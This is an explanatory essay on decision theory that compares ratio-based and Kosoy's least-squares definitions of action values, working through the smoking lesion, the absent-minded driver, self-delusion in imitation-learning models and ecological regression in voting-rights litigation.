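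Even a small suspicion of determinism could then change the choice. Let q be the agent's credence that fixed facts determine its action, and suppose that q is the weight on the evidential score and is independent of the lesion. Smoking beats abstaining by 1 on the causal score and trails by 65.5 on the evidential score, so the two options are equal when 1 − q = 65.5q, or q is about 0.015. If q is higher than that, the agent should abstain. It seems odd for the choice to depend on such a slight doubt about a random number generator when smoking has the same effect whichever kind of generator the agent uses. This is less of a problem for Ahmed's bet, where the payoffs themselves depend on whether the past determines the act.

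### Sequence models that learn from their own actions

The same multiplication by p_a can cause errors in machine learning. A sequence model predicts the next item in a series from the items before it. If it learns from records of an expert at work, it can imitate the expert by drawing each action from its own predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can fail when the expert knew something the records leave out.

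In Ortega and colleagues' simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize worth 1 and the other a frog worth −1. The expert always knows which box to open, so every choice in the records leads to the prize. A model that doesn't know where the prize is can only choose at random. If it then conditions on its choice as though the expert had made it, it predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. They call this a self-delusion. They avoid it by treating the model's own actions as interventions, which leaves the probability of the prize at one half.

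The ratio formula reproduces the error if we enter the expert's action probabilities, which are 1 for the right box and 0 for the wrong one. Both boxes then score 1. If we enter the model's own probabilities, which are one half in either arrangement, both score 0. So the model's mistake is to use the expert's p instead of its own, and an evidentialist can call that a mistake too. In the lesion problem and the two-run dilemma, p is the agent's own and the correlation is real, so correcting the model's beliefs would not end the disagreement between EDT and CDT.

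When a model acts repeatedly, the error can reinforce itself. (EDT is also harder to define in this setting. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) finds two natural ways to extend EDT to a series of actions, but only one for CDT.) Ortega and colleagues tested a model on a game with five levers. The best lever pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. After each pull, a model that conditions on its own actions multiplies the probability of each hypothesis about the best lever by how likely the expert would be to make that pull under that hypothesis, and by how likely the result would be. A model that treats its actions as interventions multiplies only by how likely the result would be.

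Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. Each lever began with a 20% chance of being the best. With conditioning, lever 3's chance becomes

0.6 × 0.25 / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3.

The model has become more confident that lever 3 is best after a pull that failed. With an intervention, the chance is 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or about 8%. In two of the three twenty-round runs with conditioning, the model settled mostly on a wrong lever, and in one of those two it pulled lever 3 in nineteen rounds. In all three runs with interventions, it pulled the best lever in at least four of the last five rounds.

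Ortega and colleagues also wrote that the problem should be negligible when the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew, because the model can then infer little more from its own actions. They proposed training the model by letting it act and then having the expert show what they would have done at that point. This requires an expert who is available throughout training. In 2021, they considered it an open problem to get the same result from recorded demonstrations alone.

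*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats self-delusion as one case of hidden confounding in imitation learning. A familiar example is a self-driving car that learns from human drivers and whose input includes its own dashboard. A hazard on the road makes the driver brake and also turns on the brake light, so the system may learn to brake whenever the light is on. Here the light corresponds to smoking and the hazard to the lesion.

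*Do-JEPA* (2026) finds a similar weakness in world models, which learn from records how a situation changes after each action so that a planner can choose between actions. If a hidden cause affected both the recorded actions and their outcomes, a model can fit the records well while attributing the change to the wrong variable. Its prediction error doesn't reveal the mistake, just as an accurate record of smokers' health would not reveal that smoking is harmless. *Do-JEPA* isolates an action's effect by comparing two predicted futures that have the same state, history and noise and differ only in the action. This corresponds to comparing U_a for two actions within a single world.

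There is also evidence that language models respond strongly to statements in their own reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted a model's reasoning and added a sentence saying that its second-choice action was correct. They analysed 201 cases in which the model had gone on to take a different action from the one suggested. The model's preference always switched to the suggested action when it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. This is weaker evidence of self-delusion than the lever game, because the researchers wrote the sentence themselves and included an explicit claim about the right move. A direct test would compare the model's response to an action it had sampled itself with its response to the same action chosen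 by an informed expert.

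## What definition did Kosoy propose instead?

Kosoy's proposal is to look for values of the actions that best account for the differences in utility between worlds. If each action a were worth u*_a wherever the agent took it, a world with action probabilities p_a would be worth Σ p_a u*_a. Kosoy chooses the list of values, u*, that brings this prediction as close as possible to the actual utility. The measure of closeness is the average squared error, so u* minimises

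E[(u − Σ p_a u*_a)²].

This is a linear regression of utility on the action probabilities, in which each world is a data point weighted by its prior probability. The entry u*_a is the least-squares value of action a.

In the example with two versions of a program, the 80% world is worth 9 and the 20% world is worth 6. Write x and y for the values of actions 1 and 2. Both predictions are exactly right if

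0.8x + 0.2y = 9,
0.2x + 0.8y = 6.

Adding the equations gives x + y = 15. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.6(x − y) = 3, so x − y = 5. The least-squares values are 10 and 5, which are the payments the owner receives, whereas the ratio values were 8.4 and 6.6.

Neither version always takes action 1, so the least-squares fit extrapolates from the difference between them to estimate what a program that always took action 1 would earn. The resulting value can therefore be higher than the utility in the best world or lower than the utility in the worst, which is impossible for a ratio value.

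The usual constant term would be redundant in this regression because the action probabilities sum to 1 in every world. For example, adding 2 to every action's value already adds 2 to every prediction.

### The matrix equation

Usually no list of values fits every world exactly, and we need a way to find the best compromise. With two actions, let r = u − p_1 x − p_2 y be the error in each world. If we change x by a small amount t, the average squared error becomes

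E[(r − p_1 t)²] = E[r²] − 2t E[p_1 r] + t² E[p_1²].

Suppose E[p_1 r] is positive. A small positive t then lowers the total, because t² is much smaller than t. If E[p_1 r] is negative, a small negative t does the same. So at the minimum E[p_1 r] must be zero, and by the same argument E[p_2 r] must be zero too. Writing out r in these two conditions gives

E[p_1²] x + E[p_1 p_2] y = E[u p_1],
E[p_1 p_2] x + E[p_2²] y = E[u p_2].

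The expectations are just numbers, so these are ordinary simultaneous equations. For the two-version program they are

0.34x + 0.16y = 4.2,
0.16x + 0.34y = 3.3,

and x = 10, y = 5 solves them.

With more actions there is one equation and one unknown for each. The equation for action a is

Σ E[p_a p_b] u*_b = E[u p_a], summed over all the actions b.

Matrix notation packs these into one line. Write p as a column of numbers and p^t as the same numbers in a row. Then pp^t is a square table with p_a p_b in row a and column b, and the equations become

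E[pp^t] u* = E[up].

The same method works for the first three-action example, in which the ratio formula put action 2 above action 1. Write z for the value of action 3. After multiplying through by 12, the equations are

x + z = 10,
4y = 32,
x + 5z = 10.

The first and third equations give z = 0 and x = 10, and the second gives y = 8. These are the true payments, in the right order. In general, if each action has a fixed payment, the payments predict every world's utility without error, so they are the least-squares values, provided that the equations have only one solution.

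### Deterministic agents

When every p_a is 0 or 1, the agent takes exactly one action in each world. For two different actions, p_a p_b is therefore always 0, while p_a² is the same as p_a. Only the diagonal of the matrix survives, and the equation for action a shrinks to

E[p_a] u*_a = E[u p_a].

Dividing by E[p_a] gives the deterministic score. In the earlier table of four worlds, the equations are 0.5x = 4 and 0.5y = 2.6, so A scores 8 and B scores 5.2, as before.

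The fit in that table is not exact, because A's two worlds are worth 10 and 0 and no single value can match both. Their weighted mean, 8, has the smallest average squared distance from them. (Minimising the absolute distance would instead give the median, 10.) In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy uses the same fact to describe a conditional expectation without mentioning conditioning. If someone learns only part of the truth about a world, the conditional expectation has the smallest average squared error of all the estimates that depend only on that part.

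### When the equations have no single answer

Take any solution and change x by s and y by t. Since E[p_1 r] and E[p_2 r] are both zero, the average squared error rises by exactly

E[(s p_1 + t p_2)²].

This is never negative, so every solution of the equations is a minimum. It is zero only if s p_1 + t p_2 = 0 in every world that has positive probability. If some s and t other than zero satisfy that condition, we can't use the data to distinguish the old values from the new ones.

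A pair of simultaneous equations has a single solution when its determinant is not zero. To find the determinant here, write m for E[p_1] and S for E[p_1²]. Since p_2 = 1 − p_1, the other entries are E[p_1 p_2] = m − S and E[p_2²] = 1 − 2m + S. The determinant is

S(1 − 2m + S) − (m − S)² = S − m² = Var(p_1).

For the two-version program, this is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. So with two actions, the least-squares values are well defined exactly when the probability of action 1 varies between worlds.

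Kosoy compares the requirement that the matrix be invertible to the requirement that an event have positive probability before one can condition on it. The two requirements coincide for a deterministic agent, because the matrix's diagonal entries are then the actions' probabilities. If an agent is certain to take action 1 in a world worth 9, the equations reduce to x = 9 and 0 = 0. Action 1 therefore has value 9, while action 2 could have any value, just as the ratio formula gives 0/0 for it.

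If there is one world and the agent tosses a fair coin, the values of the two actions, x and y, are not determined. With a utility of 7.5, both equations reduce to 0.25x + 0.25y = 3.75, which holds for x = 10 and y = 5, but also for x = 5 and y = 10. Kosoy rejected the ratio formula because it gives an answer for a single world, and so considers it correct that this definition gives none. An owner who has to choose may find this unhelpful, but it is better than concluding without evidence that the actions are equally good.

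Adding worlds doesn't always help. A million worlds in which the agent tosses the same coin still leave Var(p_1) at zero. With three actions, two worlds are never enough. In the earlier example where the ratio formula ranked the best action last, a perfect fit requires only that

0.2x + 0.8z = 2,
0.5y + 0.5z = 4.

The true payments of 10, 8 and 0 satisfy both equations, but so do 2, 6 and 2, which would make action 2 the best. A unique answer requires a set of worlds, equal in number to the actions, in which no world's list of action probabilities is a weighted sum of the other worlds' lists.

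When the matrix is invertible and the payments are fixed, the values don't depend on the prior. An owner who is 99% sure that the 80% version is running still gets 10 and 5, although the ratio values now differ by only about 0.11. The definition stops giving values only when the owner is completely certain. An agent with perfect knowledge of its own action probabilities has that certainty, though its design could prevent such knowledge.

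### From least-squares values to ratio values

Dividing the equation for action a by E[p_a] gives

E[u p_a] / E[p_a] = Σ (E[p_a p_b] / E[p_a]) u*_b, summed over all the actions b.

This is the earlier formula for a second run in the same world, with least-squares values in place of fixed payments. In this form it holds for any utility, even when the fit is poor.

Anyone who knows the action probabilities can therefore calculate the ratio values from the least-squares values. If the equations have many solutions, they all give the same ratio values. In the fair-coin world, for example, 10 and 5 average to 7.5, and so do 15 and 0. Calculating the least-squares values from the ratio values requires solving the equations, which gives a single answer only if the matrix is invertible.

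With two actions, the gap between the ratio values is ρ times the gap between the least-squares values, where ρ is the correlation between two runs. Least squares undoes this shrinkage by dividing by ρ. Since ρ is positive whenever the least-squares values are unique, both rules rank the two actions the same way. Least squares therefore can't fix a ranking of two actions that is wrong for some other reason, such as a hidden cause.

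### Estimating what one has no time to calculate

Kosoy wanted a definition for agents that have all the information they need but not enough time to work out what follows from it. Kosoy illustrates this kind of uncertainty with a car whose licence plate reads 7614829. A friend bets that the number is composite, at odds of 10 to 1 in your favour. You can't test it for primality in your head, but you can see that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. Numbers of that size that pass those checks are prime a little more than one time in five, so you accept the bet. (You lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099.)

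An optimal predictor makes such estimates as well as its resources allow. Let f be the function that gives the exact answer for each input, and draw the inputs from some known distribution. An efficient algorithm P is optimal if, for every rival Q with similar limits on its resources,

E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + a negligible error.

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the parameters. These parameters describe the size of the problem and the available computing resources. An error is "negligible" if it belongs to a chosen class of errors that become small, in a specified sense, as the parameters grow.

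An optimal predictor need not be accurate. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and for some of them, no efficient algorithm can use the output to guess a particular bit of the input noticeably better than chance. Kosoy proves that the constant guess of 1/2 is optimal for such a bit.

A closely related definition, which Kosoy calls orthogonality, requires the error P − f to have a negligible average product with anything an efficient algorithm could compute. If an efficient algorithm could detect a pattern in the errors, one could use it to improve P. The conditions E[p_1 r] = 0 and E[p_2 r] = 0 came from the same reasoning.

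### Why the predictor is random

*Reflection with optimal predictors*, an earlier post in Kosoy's series, compares the advice that an optimal predictor receives to the result of a calculation done beforehand, which may take a great deal of computation. Random advice corresponds to a random calculation of this kind.

When the question is fixed, an optimal predictor doesn't need random advice, because one can replace the random draw with whichever advice string gives the smallest error. Decision theory is harder because agents predict themselves and each other, so changing the predictor also changes what it has to predict.

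Suppose a program outputs 1 if its predictor's estimate is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 0.499 makes the output 1, and an estimate of 0.501 makes it 0, so a predictor that always gives the same estimate is badly wrong. But if the predictor uses random advice to choose between 0.499 and 0.501 with equal probability, the program's average output is 1/2, and both estimates are within 0.001 of that average.

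*Reflection with optimal predictors* proves that a system of predictors with short random advice exists whenever each computation depends continuously, in a technical sense, on the predictors' programs. This example meets that condition. A second theorem allows fixed advice for finite systems, but requires the computations to depend smoothly on the predictions themselves. *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* applies such systems to games. Players who pick the action with the highest predicted utility reach an approximate equilibrium, where no player could gain much by switching to another strategy within their computing limits.

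For an agent that consults such a predictor, p_a is the fraction of advice draws that lead the agent to take action a on a given input, and it can be any number from 0 to 1.

### The logical version of least squares

Kosoy calls the logical counterpart of the regression a relative estimation problem. It consists of a finite set of actions, a distribution of inputs, a function f that gives the utility for each input, and a function g that gives the list of action probabilities. A predictor P looks at an input and returns a list with one value for each action. The aim is to minimise

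E[(g^t P − f)²],

where g^t P is the sum of the values weighted by the action probabilities. This is the earlier formula with f for utility, g for p and P for u*.

One difference is that P may return a different list for each input. If the predictor could calculate f and g exactly, every input would be like the single world with the coin, where one equation has to determine several values. The method works only because the predictor can't do this. Inputs that it doesn't have time to tell apart serve the same purpose as the different worlds did earlier.

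Under Kosoy's uniqueness theorem, if P and P′ are both orthogonal predictors for the same problem, then E[(g^t (P − P′))²] is negligible, except on a negligible set of parameter settings. This is a weak form of agreement, since the lists (10, 5) and (15, 0) would count as the same in the fair-coin world, where both give a prediction of 7.5.

The matrix theorem constructs a solution from orthogonal optimal predictors for each entry of gg^t and fg. For each input, these estimates replace the expectations in the simultaneous equations. The solution is a list that forms an orthogonal predictor for the relative problem. The theorem requires the estimated matrix to be invertible for every input, with a limit γ on how much its inverse can magnify errors. The permitted error grows with γ².

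The matrix for the two-version program multiplies the list (1, 1) by 0.5 and the list (1, −1) by 0.18. These factors are its eigenvalues. Solving the equations reverses the multiplication, so a mistake about the difference between E[up_1] and E[up_2] grows by a factor of 1/0.18, or about 5.6. If the owner is 99% sure of the version, the smaller eigenvalue is about 0.0053 and errors can grow by a factor of about 190. The exact values are still 10 and 5, but someone working from estimates could get answers far from them.

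If the smallest eigenvalue is at least 1/γ and the values are bounded, the stability theorem implies that any two predictors nearly agree on the value of each action separately, including actions that the agent is unlikely to take on that input. The bound on their average squared difference is proportional to γ⁵, so the theorem is informative only if the other errors shrink fast enough to compensate.

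Finally, a corollary covers the case in which each action has its own payoff for each input and the utility is the average of these payoffs, weighted by the action probabilities. If an efficient algorithm can predict the payoffs almost perfectly and the eigenvalue condition holds, the matrix method recovers them. This is the logical counterpart of getting 10 and 5 for the two-version program. The corollary is reassuring, but it assumes that the payoffs are easy to work out and only the agent's choice is hard. It doesn't cover payoffs that depend on something the predictor can't work out and that also affects the choice.

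### Taylor's objection to impossible worlds

Jessica Taylor argues in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* that it is a mistake to reason about logically impossible worlds. In Taylor's example, a robot learns that its source code is A and takes action X, though it could apparently have taken Y. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X. If the robot had taken Y, A would have returned Y on the same input, which contradicts a mathematical fact.

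Taylor notes that nobody has given a good account of incoherent worlds, and thinks this is because reasoning about one eventually leads to a contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so "Y would have earned 10" and "Y would have earned nothing" would both follow.

Taylor offers two replacements. In the first, the agent is uncertain what it will do and considers what follows if it does X or if it does Y, and there is no fact about what would have happened. In the second, which Taylor came to prefer, a robot that took Y would have had different source code. It would not have seen that its code was A, so the imagined world is consistent.

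Kosoy's definition is less exposed to the objection than it may seem. The predictor estimates averages over inputs, and f and g have their true values on each input. It doesn't assume that A returns Y and then deduce the consequences. The one-in-five chance for the licence plate likewise summarises many numbers, each of which is either prime or not. Impossible worlds are a way to picture the uncertainty of someone who can't tell such inputs apart.

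Kosoy also proves a theorem about ordinary conditional probability. If it is hard enough to find out that a condition is false, then all optimal estimators give nearly the same probabilities conditional on it, even for inputs where it is false. So a "what if" question can have a definite answer for a reasoner with limited time. The theorem shows only that this answer is well defined, not whether an agent should act on it.

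*Sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals* proposes a more general rule, under which an agent may use any logical hypothesis it doesn't know to be false. Someone who hasn't factorised 3,871 can suppose it is prime and infer that 11,613, which is three times as large, is not. Once they find that 7 divides 3,871, they drop the supposition and whatever depended on it. An agent can treat its possible outputs the same way until it finishes deciding. This rule doesn't help Taylor's robot, which asks its question after running the simulation, but a robot doesn't need that answer while it is still choosing.

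Taylor accepts part of this, saying in the discussion under *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* that an agent's uncertainty about its own action may involve worlds that are inconsistent in ways it can't detect before it decides. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to handle these worlds. Taylor's first replacement relies on "if" statements that count as true whenever their first half is false. An agent that proves it will not take Y can then also prove that taking Y would be a disaster, and may avoid Y for that reason. Least squares doesn't have this problem, because it gives no value for Y when the agent is certain not to take Y.

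The second replacement also has a problem. Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of agents, asked Taylor to consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between going left for a reward of 10 and going right for a reward of 5. After long experience, it should keep going left. But a consistent world in which its code makes it go right, despite everything it has seen, might be very different from the real one, and the reward for going right there might be 100. The agent could then go right because of a reward that doesn't exist in its own world. Taylor replied that imagining the code of a perfect maximiser choosing the worse path is even stranger, but agreed that the problem resembles the smoking lesion and expected policy-dependent source code to share a lot with EDT.

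## When does the least-squares value fail?

Kosoy's definition does worse on the smoking lesion than the ratio formula. In that example, the lesion lowers utility by 100 and raises the probability of smoking from 0.1 to 0.9, while smoking itself adds 1. The world-level utility is 0.9 × (−99) + 0.1 × (−100) = −99.1 with the lesion and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 without it. Write x for the least-squares value of smoking and y for that of abstaining. With only two kinds of world, the fit is exact:

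0.9x + 0.1y = −99.1,
0.1x + 0.9y = 0.1.

Adding the equations gives x + y = −99. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.8(x − y) = −99.2, so x − y = −124. The values are −111.5 for smoking and 12.5 for abstaining.

Payoffs in the example range from −100 to 1, so neither value is a possible payoff. The causal value of smoking is −19, which is 1 higher than the −20 for not smoking. The outcome-level ratio value of smoking is 65.5 lower than that of not smoking, and the least-squares value is 124 lower.

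### Why the error grows

Let L be 1 in worlds with the lesion and 0 in the others, and let p be the probability of smoking. Then u = p − 100L. With two actions, the gap between the least-squares values is the slope of the regression line, Cov(u, p) / Var(p), which here is

1 − 100 × Cov(L, p) / Var(p) = 1 − 100 × 0.128 / 0.1024 = 1 − 125.

The 1 is the true effect of smoking. The −125 is damage from the lesion that the regression attributes to smoking.

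With the same world-level utilities, the ratio formula multiplies this whole gap by the correlation between two runs, ρ, about 0.53. Removing that shrinkage restores the full effect of smoking but also enlarges the error.

Least squares does worse when the link between the lesion and smoking is weaker. Suppose the agent smokes with probability 0.51 if it has the lesion and 0.49 if it doesn't. Smoking is then almost no evidence of the lesion, and the outcome-level ratio formula gives smoking a value only 0.28 lower than abstaining. But least squares divides a difference of nearly 100 in utility by a difference of 0.02 in p, which gives values of −2,549 for smoking and 2,450 for abstaining.

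### The action probability as an instrument

Economists and epidemiologists make the same division on purpose, in a method called instrumental variables. Suppose a health service sends a letter about a vaccine to half of its patients, chosen at random. The letter raises uptake from 20% to 80% and cuts average sick days from 6 to 3. If the vaccine works equally well for everyone, it prevents 3 / 0.6 = 5 sick days per person vaccinated. The letter is the instrument, and the calculation doesn't require comparing people who chose the vaccine with people who refused it.

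In Kosoy's regression, p is the instrument. Let A be 1 when the agent takes action 1 and 0 when it takes action 2. The instrumental-variables estimate is Cov(u, p) / Cov(A, p). A has mean p within each world, so Cov(A, p) = Var(p), and the estimate equals the least-squares gap.

The method is sound only if the instrument is related to the outcome solely through the treatment. The estimate would be wrong if the health service had written mainly to its frailest patients, or if the letter had also persuaded people to stop drinking. The lesion problem resembles the first case, because agents with a high p are already in worse health.

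The two-run Prisoner's Dilemma resembles the second, because a higher p also makes the other run more likely to cooperate. A run's average payoff is 1 + p, so the least-squares values are 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Unlike the ratio values, these are the same for every ρ above zero. They measure the effect of changing the algorithm, as Soares and Fallenstein would want. Whether this is an error depends on whether the agent is choosing one run's action or the disposition behind both runs. The lesion problem has no such ambiguity, because changing the agent's disposition would not remove the lesion.

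Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, give a sufficient condition for the same matrix equation to recover the right averages, in a problem about voters. In the notation used here, the average of each U_b, the utility of taking action b, must be the same at every value of p. World-level utility is Σ p_b U_b, so under this condition

E[u p_a] = Σ E[p_a p_b U_b] = Σ E[p_a p_b] E[U_b], summed over all the actions b.

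The causal values E[U_b] therefore solve Kosoy's equations. The condition fails in the lesion problem, because smoking is worth −99 where p = 0.9 and 1 where p = 0.1.

An average of possible payoffs can't lie outside their range. A least-squares value of −111.5 is outside that range, so the condition must be false. The ratio formula can't reveal this failure in the same way, because it never produces a value outside the range. A least-squares value inside the range doesn't show whether the condition holds.

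If the reasoner knows which worlds contain the lesion, they can run a separate regression for each group. The condition then only has to hold within each group, but p also has to vary within each group. In the original example p is constant within each group, so the equations have no unique solution. If agents with the lesion smoked with probability 0.85 or 0.95, for reasons unrelated to their health, their utilities would be −99.15 and −99.05, and the regression would recover −99 for smoking and −100 for abstaining.

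### The absent-minded driver

Least squares can also fail when there is no hidden cause, if utility isn't a straight-line function of p. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver passes two identical exits on the way home and can't remember at either one whether it is the first. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. A driver who continues with probability p at each exit gets, on average,

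u = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Always continuing pays 1 and always exiting pays 0.

Suppose the reasoner's prior for p is uniform between 0 and 1. Write x for the value of continuing and y for that of exiting. Then E[p²] = E[(1 − p)²] = 1/3 and E[p(1 − p)] = 1/6, while E[up] = 7/12 and E[u(1 − p)] = 5/12. After multiplying by 12, the equations are

4x + 2y = 7,
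2x + 4y = 5,

so continuing has a value of 1.5 and exiting has a value of 0.5. Other priors give quite different values.

| Prior for p | Value of exiting | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 or 0.4, equally likely | 0.24 | 2.44 |
| 0.8 or 1, equally likely | 2.4 | 1 |

In the last row, utility is 1.28 at p = 0.8 and 1 at p = 1. A straight line fits these two points perfectly and reaches 2.4 at p = 0, but a driver who followed these values and always exited would get a utility of 0.

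The prior affects the least-squares values here, unlike when payments were fixed, because the regression fits a straight line to part of a curve. If p is either a or b, the gap between the values of continuing and exiting is 4 − 3(a + b), which is positive when the average of a and b is below 2/3. The sign of the gap shows in which direction a driver with p between a and b should adjust p. For example, with a = 0.8 and b = 1, the gap is negative, and exiting a little more often would help. But the ends of the line are not the payoffs of always exiting and always continuing. If a and b are both very close to 2/3, the two actions have nearly equal values of about 4/3, even though doing either one every time would be worse.

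An agent's average payoff can depend on other people's predictions of her and still be linear in her probability of taking an action. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoffs are 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only Theodora cooperates and 0 if only Dorothea does. In one version, Dorothea is given medication while she decides, and with probability 0.2 it makes her choose at random. If she would cooperate with probability p without it, she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1 with it, and she expects Theodora to count as cooperating with that same probability. Her average payoff is then 2.1 +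 0.8p, so a regression on p gives the correct averages of 2.9 for p = 1 and 2.1 for p = 0. In another version, Dorothea takes no medication, and Theodora's chance of cooperating at each decision is 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Dorothea's average payoff is then not linear in p, since she gets about 2.08 if she is certain to cooperate or certain to defect, but about 2.19 if she cooperates with probability 0.88.

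### Is a mixed decision worth the average of its parts?

Kosoy's regression predicts that a random agent's utility is the average of its actions' values, weighted by their probabilities. Philosophers have disputed a similar rule for mixed decisions, in which an agent chooses a set of probabilities instead of a single action. Frank Arntzenius (2008) and David Wallace (2010) proposed mixed decisions to help causal theorists with problems where any definite choice gives the agent a reason to change its mind. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that their method averages the wrong numbers in many of these problems.

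In one of Plommer's examples, a game show host has put $100 in whichever of two boxes he foresaw the contestant would not open. Opening box A also earns a $10 bonus. On Arntzenius's theory, the contestant should open A with probability 11/20. They then think the money is in B with probability 11/20, so opening A is worth 0.45 × 100 + 10 = 55 and opening B is worth 0.55 × 100 = 55. The average is also 55. But the host foresees which box the contestant ends up opening, so the contestant never gets the $100. The decision is really worth 0.55 × 10 = 5.5.

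Plommer compares this to a bet about two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs. An even bet of $100 on Tim's species is fair whichever species you back. But if you must back "dog" when Tom is a cat and "cat" when Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose $100. Averaging the values of the two fair bets gives $0 instead of −$100, because the average leaves out the connection between which bet you make and whether you win.

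Plommer accepts the averaging when the host foresees only the probabilities. Suppose the host puts the money in B if the probability of opening A is above 11/20, in A if it is below 11/20, and randomises at exactly 11/20. The mixed decision is then worth 55.

The regression can fail with the opposite host. If the host foresees the box itself, a contestant who opens A with probability p gets 10p on average, which is linear in p, and the least-squares values of 10 and 0 average to Plommer's 5.5. If the host foresees only p, the average is 110p below 11/20 and 100 − 90p above it. A prior on p = 0.2 and p = 0.4 then gives values of 110 for A and 0 for B, and a prior on p = 0.6 and p = 0.8 gives 10 and 100. Each pair is correct as long as the money stays where it is. But if a contestant always opened A, the host would expect this and put the money in B, and the contestant would get $10. A contestant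 who always opened B would get nothing. The averaging rule works for Plommer here because it compares boxes whose contents are fixed, whereas the regression compares contestants with different values of p.

The dispute extends to cases with no predictor. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, which is worth −100 to him if he is one and 10 if he isn't. His probability of being one is 0.95 if he presses and 0.05 if he doesn't. On Arntzenius's theory, Paul should press with probability 1/22, and that decision has value 0. Plommer values it at (0.95 × (−100) + 0.05 × 10) / 22, or about −4.3. One objection is that the result of a random draw can't reveal anything about Paul's mental health. Plommer replies that pressing would then not be evidence of psychopathy, which contradicts the description of the case. In Kosoy's model, the objection is right about the draw, since each world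 fixes p and the action is then drawn independently of everything else. Pressing can still be evidence of psychopathy in that model, but only because it is evidence about p.

### Scoring policies instead of actions

The driver avoids the mistake if the options are policies, meaning whole sets of action probabilities. Cooper and colleagues judge policies by what the agent would have wanted to commit to before the problem began, which for the driver is p = 2/3. In Kosoy's setting, each world fixes one policy, so a policy's score is the ordinary conditional expectation from the deterministic case. If p is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1, these policies score 1.28 and 1, so the driver would choose 0.8 instead of always exiting.

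This approach can score only policies that occur in some world, so it gives no value for p = 2/3 here. A reasoner who knows that there are two exits could add p² to the regression and recover 4p − 3p² from any three values of p. With only two values, many curves would fit equally well.

Piccione and Rubinstein showed that the best policy is also compatible with causal reasoning at the exits if the driver assigns probabilities to being at each exit in proportion to how often they expect to be there. With p = 2/3, these probabilities are 0.6 for the first exit and 0.4 for the second. Leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit, if the driver follows the same policy at the second, and 1 at the second, which averages to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The driver therefore has no reason to depart from the policy, but because the two actions score equally, the driver can't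 use their scores to choose 2/3 in the first place.

Scoring policies doesn't solve the lesion problem. The policy of smoking with probability 0.9 scores −99.1 and that of smoking with probability 0.1 scores 0.1, so the agent would still avoid smoking because of a lesion that its choice can't affect.

### Seventy years of ecological regression

Social scientists have long used the same equation to estimate how groups vote. Ballots are secret, so election results show how a precinct voted but not how each group within it voted. In 1953, Leo Goodman proposed regressing the precincts' results on the groups' shares of their voters, a method known as ecological regression. A precinct corresponds to a world, a group's share to an action probability, the precinct's overall result to u, and the group's own voting rate to U_a. The coefficients estimate how each group voted if a group's voting rate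 is unrelated to its share of the precinct, which Goodman warned against assuming.

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) had already shown how misleading such data could be. In the 1930 US census, 9.9% of foreign-born people aged ten or over were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the country. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was 0.118 across individuals, but the correlation between the two percentages across the nine census divisions was −0.619. This would happen if immigrants settled mainly where other people were more literate, in which case region has the same role as the lesion. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was positive at both levels, but it was 0.946 across divisions and 0.203 across individuals.

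Courts nevertheless came to rely on ecological regression in cases about racial discrimination in voting. Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1990), in *Ecological Regression and Voting Rights*, examined its use in a lawsuit against Los Angeles County, for whose lawyers they had worked as consultants. The plaintiffs' experts had estimated the support for Hispanic candidates in twelve partisan elections. For one candidate, the regression method put support among Hispanic voters at 231%. For another, it put support among other voters at −5%. (The experts usually divided the result of one regression by that of another, so a small denominator could magnify an error.)

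Freedman and colleagues proposed a "neighborhood model", which assumes that every group in a precinct has the same rate of support. It estimates Hispanic support with the ratio formula, which multiplies each precinct's overall rate by its number of Hispanic voters, adds up the products and divides by the total number of Hispanic voters. This gave 39% and 3% in place of the two impossible figures. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* (2018) argues that most regressions of this kind impose the neighborhood model without the researchers realising it.

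Party registration allowed a test, because the county's records gave the true figures.

| Share registered as Democrats | Hispanic | Other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figure | 66.8% | 53.5% | 13.3 points |
| Ecological regression | 80.5% | 50.1% | 30.4 points |
| Neighborhood model | 61.0% | 54.5% | 6.5 points |

The ratio formula roughly halved the gap, and least squares more than doubled it. Both groups were more likely to be Democrats in heavily Hispanic precincts. Among Hispanic registrants, the trend in the Democratic share ran from 54% in precincts with hardly any Hispanic registrants to 90% in precincts where nearly everyone was Hispanic. Least squares extended its line towards the nearly all-Hispanic precincts, although most Hispanic voters lived where they were a minority. The ratio formula is not better in general. When Freedman and colleagues checked both models against exit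 polls, each was wrong in some elections, and they concluded that surveys were better than either.

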